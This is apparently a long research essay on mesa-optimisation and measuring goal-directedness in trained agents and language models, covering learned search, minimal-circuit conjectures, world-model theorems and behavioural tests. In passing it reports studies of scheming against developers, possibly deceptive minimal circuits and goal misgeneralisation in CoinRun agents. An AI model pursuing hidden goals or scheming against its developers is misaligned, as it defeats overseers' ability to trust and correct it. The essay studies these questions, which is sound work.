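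Finally, $x$ has a maximum, because a trained model can do only so much computation before it acts. A decision tree that makes one pass per move has no spare steps for comparing options, so its $x$ is zero however varied the environment, and training shapes only its questions and answers. A feed-forward network, in which information passes once through a fixed number of layers, might do a little search. If its maximum were x = 10, its total at N = 200 would be 59.5 bits, compared with 50 without search and 100 with no maximum. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can take far more steps. If the toy model is roughly right, training such a language model on very varied tasks should favour search more than training a decision tree or a feed-forward network would.

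### A short program or a long list of rules

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training might produce a search even in an environment that never varies, because a search can be a compact way to write down a complicated policy. Suppose a model must get through one particular maze with 100,000 junctions, each offering a left and a right turn. Storing the route takes 100,000 bits, one for each junction. A program that explores a maze and returns a path to the exit takes perhaps a dozen lines of code, or a few thousand bits. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce this program, and the model could then solve every maze, of any size, although its training contained only one.

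The argument applies only to tasks with structure that a model can exploit. Random labels can't be compressed, so a classifier trained on them can only memorise them.

The argument also needs a reason why training would favour short descriptions. Programmers often penalise large weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) or make parts of the network share weights, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without such measures. Some people also argue from counting. In a network with 100 weights that can each take ten values, a policy that depends on only 20 weights leaves the other 80 free to vary, so $10^{80}$ settings produce it. Only $10^{60}$ settings produce a policy that depends on 40 weights. If training resembled a random draw from all the settings that score well, it would arrive at the more compact policy far more often.

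But "simple" has more than one meaning. Joe Carlsmith finds that similar arguments, about whether AI systems will scheme against their developers, are often too vague about which notion of simplicity they use and how gradient descent is supposed to select for it. In the maze argument, "simple" means short code, but gradient descent adjusts weights, and short code doesn't always mean few weights. A programmer can repeat a step 30 times with a short loop, but a feed-forward network has no loops, so it needs a separate copy of the step in each of 30 layers.

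The comparison with evolution is weaker here too. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, so the brain's design has to fit into a much smaller genome. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and note that deep learning has none, because it sets the weights directly.

A more basic problem for the argument is that code length ignores running time. One of the shortest programs for sorting a pack of cards shuffles them until they are in order. With ten cards, that takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because they would rather save their own time than the computer's. In ordinary deep learning, programmers fix the size of the network and the number of steps it takes in advance, and gradient descent favours whatever scores best within those limits. Any capacity used to compare plans is unavailable for better rules.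 On this view, gradient descent will usually produce a loose collection of rules. Search might still do better in tasks such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for rules to exploit.

This is a good objection to the claim that training favours search, but it doesn't rule out goals. The robot that drives straight towards a charging station's stored location has a goal in the internal sense although it never searches, and a network could work the same way.

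Defenders of the compression argument reply that the objection assumes a wasteful kind of search, one that lists whole plans and scores each of them. Someone planning a train journey from Lisbon to Warsaw chooses a few large cities on the way and then plans each leg by the same method, rather than listing every possible sequence of trains. Similarly, a path-finding program in a maze can measure the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls, and explore the most promising directions first. Such shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the destination, so a model could learn them once and reuse them for many goals. A single compact procedure that accepts any destination could then solve both the whole problem and its parts.

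The reply makes learned search more plausible, but only for a model that is given many different problems and has enough steps to solve the parts one after another. It also makes searching harder to distinguish from following rules, since such a search relies mostly on the shortcuts.

Some tasks have no known shortcuts. An example is a game in which two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after every move. The first player wins if the result begins with a 1 after ten moves. Cryptographers design these functions to leave no usable patterns, so nobody knows a better way to choose a first move than to work through the 1,024 possible sequences of moves. Most practical tasks fall somewhere between this game and noughts and crosses, and the argument about compression isn't enough to tell where without examining the task itself.

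Pressure towards short descriptions makes a decision tree share questions between situations. The grid-world tree is shorter than a table with four entries because each branch covers two cells, but shortening it further would never turn it into a search. A feed-forward network can also save space by sharing features between situations, but it needs extra weights each time it repeats a step. The argument applies much better to a model that writes out its reasoning, because the model uses the same weights for every word and can repeat a step many times without extra weights.

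Hubinger and colleagues suggest another reason why language models in particular might learn to search. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts what people do may need to represent how they plan, and it could use the same process to make its own plans. This is speculative, since patterns in past behaviour may be enough to predict much of what people write.

### Steps, memory and reachability

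A penalty on running time should favour rules that training has worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues argue that memory should instead favour search, because a model that can save intermediate results has more time to complete one. Recurrent networks can save these results because they pass information from one time step to the next. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports signs of search-based planning in a recurrent agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present a trained network as an example of a mesa-optimiser in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

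The effect of network size is harder to predict. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches, so Hubinger and colleagues expect greater capacity to make mesa-optimisers easier to find. But a larger network can also store more rules. A network too small to store enough rules for chess might learn to search, while a much larger one with the same training might do without search. Hubinger and colleagues also say that limited capacity pushes training towards compressed policies. On their account, search is therefore most likely in a network large enough to represent it but too small to rely on rules alone.

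Even if a search would score best, training may not be able to find it. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it can reach an algorithm only through intermediate versions, most of which improve on the one before. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. A tree search has to propose moves, predict what they lead to, evaluate the results and compare them. A network that can do three of these things may play no better than one that can do none, in which case small steps towards a search would not raise the score. The 5,000 start-up bits in the toy model stood for this difficulty. Growing a decision tree one question at a time raises a smaller version of the same problem, because two questions are sometimes useful only together, and a method that picks each split for its immediate gain may never choose the first.

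Programmers can also build a search into the system. Hubinger and colleagues think this might reduce the advantage of learning a search, since the network then only has to evaluate positions for the built-in one.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that trained networks will end up somewhere between fixed rules and search. It compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to work through many variations and relies on rules of thumb learned over years of play, including many long searches in slower games. The move approximates what a search would have found, although the grandmaster isn't optimising during that second.

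The post similarly predicts that a single pass through a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, would be a messy stack of heuristics with some elements of search. A network with n layers could perform at most n steps of a tree search, and would probably play worse that way than by using heuristics. It would also need a copy of the search step in each layer it used for search. The post cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose network still plays very strongly without its tree search, but notes that this doesn't show whether the network simulates moves internally.

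Heuristics shaped by search can also fall well short of search itself. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) examined networks trained like AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero. After the researchers removed the search, the networks still favoured sound tactical moves to some extent, but between two-thirds and six-sevenths of the behaviour had depended on the search. The remaining advantage almost disappeared on board shapes not used in training.

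The post makes testable predictions. One is that a network trained on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit, will use heuristics instead of dynamic programming. Dynamic programming is a standard exact method that adds one item at a time and works out the best value for every possible limit. One commenter expected a network with enough layers for the size of the problem to learn this method, and was told that finding this would be a reason to change one's mind. Another commenter pointed to a 12-layer transformer that learned new functions from examples in its input. It did about as well as a small network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent, which suggests that a dozen layers may have room for more optimisation than the post supposes.

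Theorems about logic circuits show more exactly what a fixed number of steps can compute. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a task in which an agent receives a circuit of logic gates whose values are all unknown. On each turn the agent picks a gate, and if the gate's inputs are known, its value becomes known with probability two-thirds. A circuit of constant depth, meaning that the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the task, can compute the best action. But computing the expected reward is P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that a fixed number of steps isn't enough to solve all such problems. A shallow network could therefore act perfectly in this task and still be too shallow to compute how much reward to expect.

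*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related limit for a different family of tasks, where no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compute the optimal values. This proof has less bearing on neural networks because it relies on majority votes being hard for shallow logic circuits to compute, and a single neural network unit that sums its inputs can compute one easily.

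A model that reasons at length can get around the limit set by its number of layers by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, much like the story-writing trees in the previous section. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) discusses experiments in which researchers trained models on written records of a path-finding search. These models did much better than models trained only on the finished solutions. The approach takes a lot of computation, because the written search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while the plan grows only linearly.

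But more steps don't guarantee that training will produce a search. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies puzzles that short programs can solve by search, but whose structure gives no clue about which way to look. It finds that these puzzles offer no faithful line of reasoning for a model to imitate. The winning entry in a competition on them scored 0.92 by having its model memorise a catalogue of candidate answers and check them. Training by imitation produced memory and checking because someone had done the searching beforehand, even though these puzzles, like the hash game, seem to require search. The finding doesn't cover models that learn by trial and error from rewards, which could discover methods that nobody demonstrated.

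### Would the smallest circuit ever search?

If following rules takes less computation than searching, perhaps the smallest possible solution to a problem never searches. Paul Christiano raised a version of this possibility in *Open question* (2018). He considered boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops, and measured their size by the number of gates. Suppose a circuit predicts well because it contains an agent that has its own aims and reasons that it should predict well. A smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just make the predictions. Hubinger and colleagues extended the idea into a conjecture, which they call speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser.

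Christiano saw two obstacles to a proof. Nobody has precisely defined the kind of agent the proof would have to exclude, and the agent's computation could be so scrambled together with the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could remove it.

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that small circuits are safe. For a large collection of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples", a circuit that stores a solution for every task grows with the number of tasks, but one that learns from the examples stays the same size. If, say, each stored solution needs 1,000 gates and the learning circuit needs a million, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. The smallest circuit for the whole collection would then search for a suitable model for each task, and those models could be dangerous even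 though the circuit is as small as possible.

A commenter objected that there is another option besides stored solutions and learning. The circuit could use nested "if" tests to identify its task and then apply a good rule for that task, roughly as a decision tree does. People need machine learning because they don't know the rules for recognising images, but the smallest circuit is the smallest one that exists, even if nobody could find it. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He would be surprised if anything were faster than a step-by-step method like gradient descent for a large enough set of such functions.

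A rough calculation supports him, at least for tables. A circuit with about $t^2$ gates can imitate a program that runs for $t$ steps. For a 40-bit input, a complete table needs about a trillion entries, whereas a search of 64,000 steps needs only about four billion gates. This advantage can disappear if the search's running time grows exponentially with the input's length. The calculation also compares search only with tables, so the smallest circuit could still consist of clever rules that nobody has thought of.

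The conjecture has limited relevance to actual training, which doesn't look for the smallest circuit. A small decision tree is fairly close to the kind of solution the conjecture describes, since it has few parts and does no search. A feed-forward network is a circuit too, but programmers choose its size in advance and usually make it much larger than the task requires, so it could have room for a search. A model that reasons at length reuses its weights, which makes it more comparable to a short program than to a small circuit, and the case for search is strongest for short programs. Christiano himself thought the question mattered mainly as a way to develop better concepts, since nearly all realistic training strongly favours simplicity.

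### What competence at many goals requires

More recent theory instead assumes an agent that already succeeds at many tasks, and derives what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching a loading bay and then returning to a charger, or a choice between sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of steps in the longest sequence. They assume that for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment, which consists of estimates of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

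The method offers the agent carefully chosen alternatives. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a box 70% of the time, and we want to find this number without touching the gripper. We give the robot a goal with two ways to achieve it. If its first move is to the left, it must then try the gripper ten times and succeed at most six times. If its first move is to the right, it must succeed more than six times. More than six successes has a probability of 65%, so a competent robot moves right. When we raise the dividing line from six to seven, "at most seven" has a probability of 62%, so the robot moves left. We can infer from the switch that the gripper works roughly 70% of the time, and setting a goal with more tries gives a more precise estimate.

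For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat{p}$, the theorem guarantees

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned a good deal about its environment if its goals are long enough. Richens and colleagues prove that the result doesn't extend to an agent that optimises only for what happens immediately after its next action, because such an agent's choices put no useful limits on the probabilities.

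Their proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although the model one can recover from an agent that acts at random is less accurate. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be good only at goals that combine at most two sequences. The number of such goals grows exponentially with depth, while the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially.

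These theorems concern the information in the agent's choices, not the computation behind them, so they don't show that training on many goals produces planners. A lookup table with the right first move for every goal would satisfy the assumptions, and one could work out the gripper's reliability from its entries in the same way. A table covering a wide range of long goals would have to be enormous, so an agent that can handle them probably uses a more compact method. But that conclusion comes from the compression argument, not the theorems. The theorems also assume that someone gives the agent its goals, so they can't show that training gave it any of its own.

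The theorems don't apply to the grid-world tree, which accepts no goals and does only one task. They apply to a feed-forward network, or to a model that reasons at length, only to the extent that it succeeds at many multi-step goals. Where it does, its choices must reflect how its environment works, whether it searches through possible futures or has learned good responses in advance.

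## Tests of goal-directedness from behaviour

Theory suggests where training might favour search, but finding out whether a particular model has a goal requires examining that model. The easiest way to start is to watch what it does. Its behaviour is direct evidence of a goal in the behavioural sense, but at best indirect evidence of one in the internal sense.

### Changing the rules and changing the route

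In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the board and the rules and runs minimax, a search that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the move with the best result against a perfect opponent. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The two play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The minimax player then still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. Shah uses the example to argue for what amounts to the behavioural sense of "goal".

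The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Shah's minimax player takes the rules as input and the table doesn't. A minimax player with the old winning condition written into its code would also lose, even though it would search as thoroughly as before. A table that listed a move for each position under each version of the rules would match the minimax player at both games.

A better test keeps the goal and changes the route to it. In the four-cell grid, the one-question tree goes right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. Starting in the top left cell, it collects the same reward as a planner. If someone then builds a wall between the top right cell and the rewarded cell below it, the tree still moves to the top right cell and then pushes against the wall forever. A planner that sees the wall goes down and then right.

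A planner that couldn't see the wall but could correct its map would still behave differently from the tree, so the difference doesn't depend on the planner having an input that the tree lacks. It would push against the wall once, find that its position hadn't changed, and go round the other way. The tree receives the same coordinates after each failed push and returns the same answer.

A test with one wall isn't enough to establish goal-directedness. The tree's twin, which goes right if y ≤ 1 and down otherwise, passes because it happens to go down first from the top left, but it has no more foresight than the tree that fails. Putting the wall between the bottom left cell and the rewarded one instead makes the twin fail and the other tree pass.

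### Why "it maximises some utility function" is too weak

Instead of running such experiments, one could say that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Coherence theorems seem to support this definition. They prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. One of the usual axioms rules out circular preferences. Someone who would pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A could keep paying until they ran out of money. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) reports that some alignment researchers believe any sufficiently capable AI will come close to maximising a coherent utility function, and that others strongly disagree.

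As with the bottle cap, one can always tailor a utility function to whatever the system does. For the tree stuck at the wall, the function would assign 1 to the history "right, down, down, down, …" and 0 to every other history. Nobody could have written this function without first watching the tree or reading its rule, and it doesn't predict what the tree would do if the wall moved. The theorems are correct, but they don't require the utility function to be about anything we would recognise as a goal.

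Shah rejects the definition too. He wants "human well-being" to count as a goal, but not "follow this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A", and he admits he has no theoretical way to separate the two kinds. In practice, researchers either restrict the goals they consider, for example to those about where the agent ends up, or penalise complicated ones.

### Agents against devices

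Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two kinds of description predicts a system better. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a thing either by its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A device description maps what the system observes directly to an action. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available step towards it. For an observer who starts out undecided, the probability that the system is an agent is

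$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{M_g(h)}{M_g(h) + M_d(h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the record of what the system observed and did. $M_g(h)$ is the probability of those actions according to the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $M_d(h)$ is the corresponding average over the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could respond only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about $10^{14}$ different rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

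| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | probably device |

On the straight path, the triangle's moves were more than 900 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon also counts as goal-directed, because that balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would take the triangle there.

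Whether a system is judged to be an agent or a device depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. When the observer considered only agents that stick to one goal, the device description scored 64.5 and the agent description 92.1, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues included agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent description's score improved to 30.3, which made it the better description.

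It also depends on how hard the system is to describe in any other way. Orseau and colleagues discuss Dennett's example of a thermostat, for which "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The grid-world tree is similar, since "right in the left column, down in the right" is about as short as "get to the bottom right corner". At the other extreme, Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Without AlphaGo's search, the network only reacts to the position on the board, but describing its mechanism would mostly mean listing a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short.

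A system can therefore look more like an agent simply because nobody understands it. Shah has the same worry. A goal might be our best model of a system because it gives precise predictions, or because we know too little to do better. The first case gives us good reason to trust the goal's predictions in situations where nobody has watched the system, but the second gives us little.

### Counting goal-directedness in bits

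MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random choice instead of with fixed rules. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the answer to this question: how much better can we predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing? For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

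The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes when it makes a decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has. The policies $\pi^{\text{maxent}}$ are models of agents that pursue $U$ with different degrees of competence. For each attainable average utility, there is a model that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure uses whichever of these models best predicts the system's decisions.

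Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get a score of 0.19, which is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit.

The same calculation works for the grid-world tree. Suppose it makes two moves from the top left cell, with a utility of 1 for ending in the rewarded cell and 0 otherwise, and a move into the edge leaves the agent where it is. The best-fitting model always reaches the rewarded cell. On the first move, right and down are both optimal, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Guessing among the four actions would give 1/4, so the gain is log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit. On the second move, only down leads from the top right cell to the reward, so the model gives it a probability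 of 1 and the gain is log₂(1) − log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The tree scores 3 bits in total, out of a possible 4 for two choices among four actions.

A planner on the open grid also scores 3 bits, so the tree is rated exactly as goal-directed as the planner, although it does no search. The formula is only about predicting behaviour, not how the system produces it, so this result is not a mistake. But it would be wrong to take the tree's score as evidence that it has a goal in the internal sense.

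The wall changes the scores. Only one of the 16 possible pairs of moves now leads from the top left to the reward, and a planner that makes this pair scores the full 4 bits. The tree makes a different pair. The model that predicts it best is one that avoids the rewarded cell and chooses evenly among the other 15 pairs, which gives the tree a score of log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits. (MEG counts consistent avoidance of an outcome as goal-directed too. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative instead.)

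The twin tree always goes down and then right, and it scores 4 bits. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score covers only the situations a policy reaches, so two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. They suggest that computing the measure under deliberately changed conditions might help. If the wall is equally likely to block either route, each tree succeeds half the time. The best-fitting model then gives the successful pair of moves a probability of 1/2 and each other pair 1/30, so both trees score about 1.05 bits.

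| Policy | Open grid | Wall below the top right cell | Wall on either route at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that goes right first | 3 | 0.09 | 1.05 |
| Twin that goes down first | 3 | 4 | 1.05 |
| Planner that sees the wall | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Varying the wall distinguishes the planner from both trees, but not from a bigger tree that first branches on the wall's position and then follows one of two stored routes. Such a tree would also score 4 in the last column, so an experimenter would have to try a third arrangement of walls to distinguish it from the planner.

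When the goal to test is unknown, as it often is, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. The tree at the wall is in the top right cell only because it's stuck. But five of the 16 pairs of moves end in that cell, so the tree scores log₂(16/5), or about 1.7 bits, for the goal of being there. That goal fits the tree much better than its reward does.

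Their own experiments used a windy grid of four rows and ten columns, where the agent has to reach a target without being blown off a cliff. As the policy made more random moves, its scores fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they widened the target from one square to four and used an optimal policy each time. The score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies succeed at an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for the target. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, since the agent always went to the nearest part of the target. An agent can therefore look strongly goal-directed towards a narrower goal than the one its reward specifies.

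### Judging a policy by its origin

Xu and Rivera begin with where a policy is likely to have come from. Someone could produce a policy by choosing every action at random. Or they could invent a random reward function and then work out a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{optimised for a random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{chosen at random})}.$$

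There are far too many reward functions to compute this directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which procedure produced a policy. If the two procedures are equally common and the classifier gives a probability $c$ that the policy was optimised for a reward, then $G = c/(1-c)$, so $c = 0.8$ gives $G = 4$. In a variant, only a few places carry any reward, on the theory that policies for such sparse rewards have to look further ahead.

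One test of goal-directedness used 10,000 randomly generated decision tasks with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever chose an action that left it in the same state, which optimised policies did less often. The next most useful was how many other states the policy could reach from where it started. A simple statistical classifier did about as well as a neural network.

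They also trained copies of Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. For some copies the loss covered every token (a word or piece of a word), and for others it covered only one or ten tokens chosen at random, which was meant to resemble a sparse reward. A classifier given the models' internal activations could tell these versions apart, even for models trained on a different set of problems. It also placed the ten-token models between the one-token and every-token models.

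This measure assumes too much to be good evidence about whether training produces goals. It treats a policy as goal-directed because someone optimised it for a reward, and that inference is what is in dispute. The one-question tree is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere except in one cell, so it is the kind of policy that the sparse variant would label goal-directed. The Llama experiment shows that different losses leave recognisable traces inside a model, but not that the traces have anything to do with goals. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary and say that a classifier is difficult to check because it is difficult to establish which systems really are goal-directed.

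### When the coin moves

An early and much-cited test of whether a trained agent pursues its reward used CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to run from the left end of a level, past enemies and obstacles, to a coin at the right end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they tended to miss the coin and carry on to the end of the level. Agents did this less often if the coin had been placed randomly more often during training.

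*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in only the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent generalised correctly although the coin had always been at the end in training. This agent kept learning in the new levels without receiving rewards there.

The objective was the same throughout, since agents earned points only for getting the coin. Whether they went for it depended on whether the coin was ever placed somewhere other than the end of the level during training. So one can't predict what an agent will pursue from its reward function alone.

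It is less clear that the agents that missed the coin had a goal at all. "It is trying to reach the end of the level" predicts their behaviour in new levels, so they have a goal in the behavioural sense, at least across those levels. But "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" also predicts it, and that is a fixed rule, much like the grid-world tree's. The end of the level was always on the right, so these runs can't distinguish the two descriptions. Levels where the agent has to double back to the left to reach the end might distinguish them. The name "goal misgeneralisation" suggests that the agents carried a goal over to the new levels, but they may have carried over only the fixed rule.

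### Language models that receive their goal in words

With a language model, the experimenter can simply state a goal and see how hard the model works at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This definition is meant to separate a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't bother. The measure is

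$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is how well the model does, $R_{\pi_0}$ is how well random actions do, and the maximum is the best that a system with the model's capabilities could do.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy, so it needs several to estimate a height reliably. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well the model measures by having it estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated heights equally well in the main task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm, and the model's real ones 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still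 score 1 if its real towers are, on average, as tall as its simulated ones.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Most scored below the maximum of 1 on at least some tasks, although no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step in a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

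Everitt and colleagues also tried measuring persistence directly. One measure was whether a model started again after they made its tower of blocks collapse, and another was how many times it measured the same block. They warn that a language model can get stuck in a loop and repeat an action out of something like habit, which looks the same from outside as determination. The decision tree that keeps pushing at the wall is persistent in this way.

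Applying the formula also requires deciding what counts as a capability. One could say that the tree stuck at the wall does everything it can towards its goal and merely lacks the ability to go round, which would make it fully goal-directed. And since the goal comes from the prompt, the test has little bearing on whether the model has goals of its own or pursues the objective it was trained on.

Arghal and colleagues ran something closer to the wall test on a language model in 2026. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with its walls, and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and from open floors to mazes. The model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and more cluttered, but its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated a grid, reflected it or swapped the start and the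 goal. The one-question tree would fail such a test, because reflecting its grid from left to right puts the reward in the bottom left cell, which the tree always leaves.

Next they added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key about two-thirds of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

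Assuming that this model was trying to reach the goal square predicts most of what it did, across many maps it had presumably never seen. This is much stronger evidence of a goal than anything from the grid-world tree. But the assigned goal doesn't fully describe the model's behaviour. Perhaps the model had learned from its training text that keys in games are usually worth having. If so, its tendency to go for the key is either a second, weaker goal or a leftover rule, and these runs don't show which.

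### Frozen trees and retrained ones

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose calling a system an agent if it would switch to another policy when its actions had different effects. They argue against definitions based only on what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent by their definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

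They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese will start going left once it has had enough trials to learn of the change. To find agents, the experimenter changes how the world works, gives the system a chance to learn of the change, and checks whether its rule for choosing actions changes too.

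Whether a system counts as an agent then depends on what one includes in it. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has modified to cool the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the modification, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer adapts after training.

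On this definition, the frozen grid-world tree is not an agent. The tree and its training loop together may well be one, because if someone puts up the wall and trains a new tree from the top left cell, the result may be the twin that goes down first. This depends on how well the loop works, since a loop that rarely finds the new solution barely adapts. In the experiments by Kohler and colleagues, direct training on rewards usually failed to find the right one-question tree even without a wall.

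This definition helps explain why it seems natural to say that the tree is after its reward. The process that made the tree does respond to where the reward is. A commenter on Shah's essay similarly suggested that goal-directed behaviour went into creating the noughts and crosses table. Shah agreed that some goal picks out the table's moves from all the possible ones, but added that this goal need not be inside the AI system. The distinction matters a good deal for safety, because a frozen policy can't change its methods when someone blocks them, but it may acquire new ones if a developer retrains it every week on the same reward.

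The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in grids is harder to classify. Its weights were frozen, but it changed its route to suit each new map because the map was part of its input. It therefore seems to qualify as an agent without retraining, at least when the prompt describes the change.

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's method requires the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning settings such as how likely the mouse is to slip. The modeller can describe the same situation with or without these labels, and the method finds an agent in one version but not the other. It also gives only a yes or no, whereas their own measure, MEG, gives a degree. They concede that Kenton's method covers changed conditions, which MEG doesn't do by default.

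### Is there anything to measure?

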